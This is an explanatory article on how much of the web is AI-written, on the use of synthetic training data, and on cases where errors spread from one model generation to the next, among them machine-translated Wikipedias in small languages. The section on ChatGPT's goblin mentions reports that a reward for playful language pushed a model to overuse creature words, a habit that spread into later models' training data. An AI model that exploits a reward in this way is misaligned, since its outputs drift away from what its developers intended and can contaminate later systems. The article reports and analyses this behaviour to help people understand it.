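Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they measure different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used a detector called Open Pangram to check almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. According to The Next Web (2026), about 10% of a sample from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI writing, compared with more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first figure is lower because much of the web is older than ChatGPT.

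The second figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that those pages are not a random sample. But Pew also cites a separate 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, based on the Internet Archive, that put the figure at 35% for newly published websites.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a count by the marketing firm Graphite, which included only articles and lists of at least 100 words. AI had written most of the text in 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) reports that Pew's figures vary by type of site, with 9.3% for .com pages, 4.6% for .org pages and about 1% for .edu and .gov pages.

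Detector errors matter most when few pages are AI-written. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages but also flags 5% of human ones, and it flags 10% of all pages, the true share is only about 6%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true share would be about 10%. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT, since nearly everything it flags there must be a false alarm. They still have to decide how to count an article that a person drafted and a model polished, which no detector can determine.

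Many pages also have too little text to classify. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts only pages with at least 500 characters of usable text, which make up 58% of the 194.9 billion page copies in Common Crawl.

If a third to a half of new text is AI-written, the web is approaching the level at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. But the share of AI text in training data may be smaller than its share on the web, because developers can drop spam, remove duplicates and give more weight to trusted sites. An AI-written page may also be accurate, so these percentages measure how much text could pass errors on to later models, rather than how many errors there are.

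### Why developers generate training data on purpose

Developers also produce synthetic data deliberately, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes an NVIDIA tool for doing so. This practice suggests that synthetic text does not always ruin a model, but the results depend heavily on how developers choose and check it.

Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on the model's own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. The company then ran the generated programs and used the resulting errors to correct them, which produced useful training data. Checks like this can make the training data more accurate than the model's unchecked output. For example, if 90% of a model's programs are right, and tests reject nine in ten of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, only about 1% of the remaining programs are wrong.

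Microsoft's Phi-4, also from 2024, got about 40% of its training text from synthetic data. It outperformed GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on some science and mathematics tests. But Microsoft reported that models trained only on synthetic data were weaker on factual knowledge and hallucinated more. This fits the bell-curve example, since generated text can provide plenty of reasoning practice but is a poor source of rare facts.

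Later training has a similar weakness. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems and found that synthetic data may reinforce skills that are already strong while weakening poorly supported ones. A developer who looked only at the average score could miss the decline.

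Whether a model collapses also depends on where its synthetic data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing, as long as all its sources ultimately draw on stable data. It collapses if errors can reach it from a model that has no stable data to draw on.

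Leading models have improved rapidly while AI text has spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that such text would soon make new models useless, but weaker evidence that it does no harm, because more computing power and better training could outweigh modest harm. The clearest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web data and one on the same amount of web data without AI-written pages, and compare them, especially on rare facts and minority languages.

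### Goblins in ChatGPT

In the best-documented loop in a commercial product, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The mentions increased again in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. Replies in that style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other replies.

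OpenAI trained the personality with a reward for playful language, and that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The habit of mentioning creatures then spread to replies in other styles. Some of the model's answers also became training examples for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to instruct its programming agent not to use them. An error can therefore reach another model even after engineers have found its cause.

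This case involved slight damage to a model as well as contamination of its data. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reusing the model's answers. The models also did not lose variety in the way the bell curve does. But goblins are easy to notice and search for. If the reward had favoured a subtle misconception about drug doses, a filter for particular words would not have removed it.

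### Invented citations and a nonsense phrase

Errors in published research can also become training data. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase with no scientific meaning. It seems to have originated when software used to digitise a 1950s paper joined words from two neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Persian later helped to spread it. The researchers found that GPT-3 completed a passage with the phrase, while older models did not, and that the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The case shows that a false phrase can enter several companies' models and persist, although AI did not make the original mistake.

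The evidence that invented citations have contaminated the research literature is much stronger than the evidence that they have made later models worse. Yin's audit found many of them in research papers. A later model could learn one as a real work, and a person checking it might find it in several other papers' reference lists and conclude that the work exists. But newer models invent far fewer citations than older ones, so the contaminated literature has not reversed that improvement so far.

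Researchers could estimate the amplification factor, m, by counting how many later papers repeat each invented reference. If nearly every invented reference appears only once, most are new and m is low. Repeated ones would suggest copying, although the same model might also give two people the same invented reference independently.

### Wikipedia in small languages

The risk is greater in languages with little text online. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. In the Greenlandic edition, one article gave Canada's population as 41. Kenneth Wehr, who managed that edition, deleted most of its articles because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them, often with machine translation.

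A few thousand bad articles would be a tiny part of a model's English training data. For a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the largest sources available, and few readers can correct it. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If synthetic text makes up 1% of the data in one language and 60% in another, and is equally inaccurate in both, the error floor is 3,600 times as high in the second. The gap is probably wider in practice, because machine translation is usually worse in small languages.

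Errors could compound if a translation program makes mistakes in Greenlandic, someone publishes them on Wikipedia, and the next program learns them as correct Greenlandic. MIT Technology Review has documented the first two steps. Poor translations from a later program would not prove the third, because models also do badly in languages for which they have too little training data. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one translation program with the machine-translated articles and another without them, then ask fluent speakers to compare their translations.
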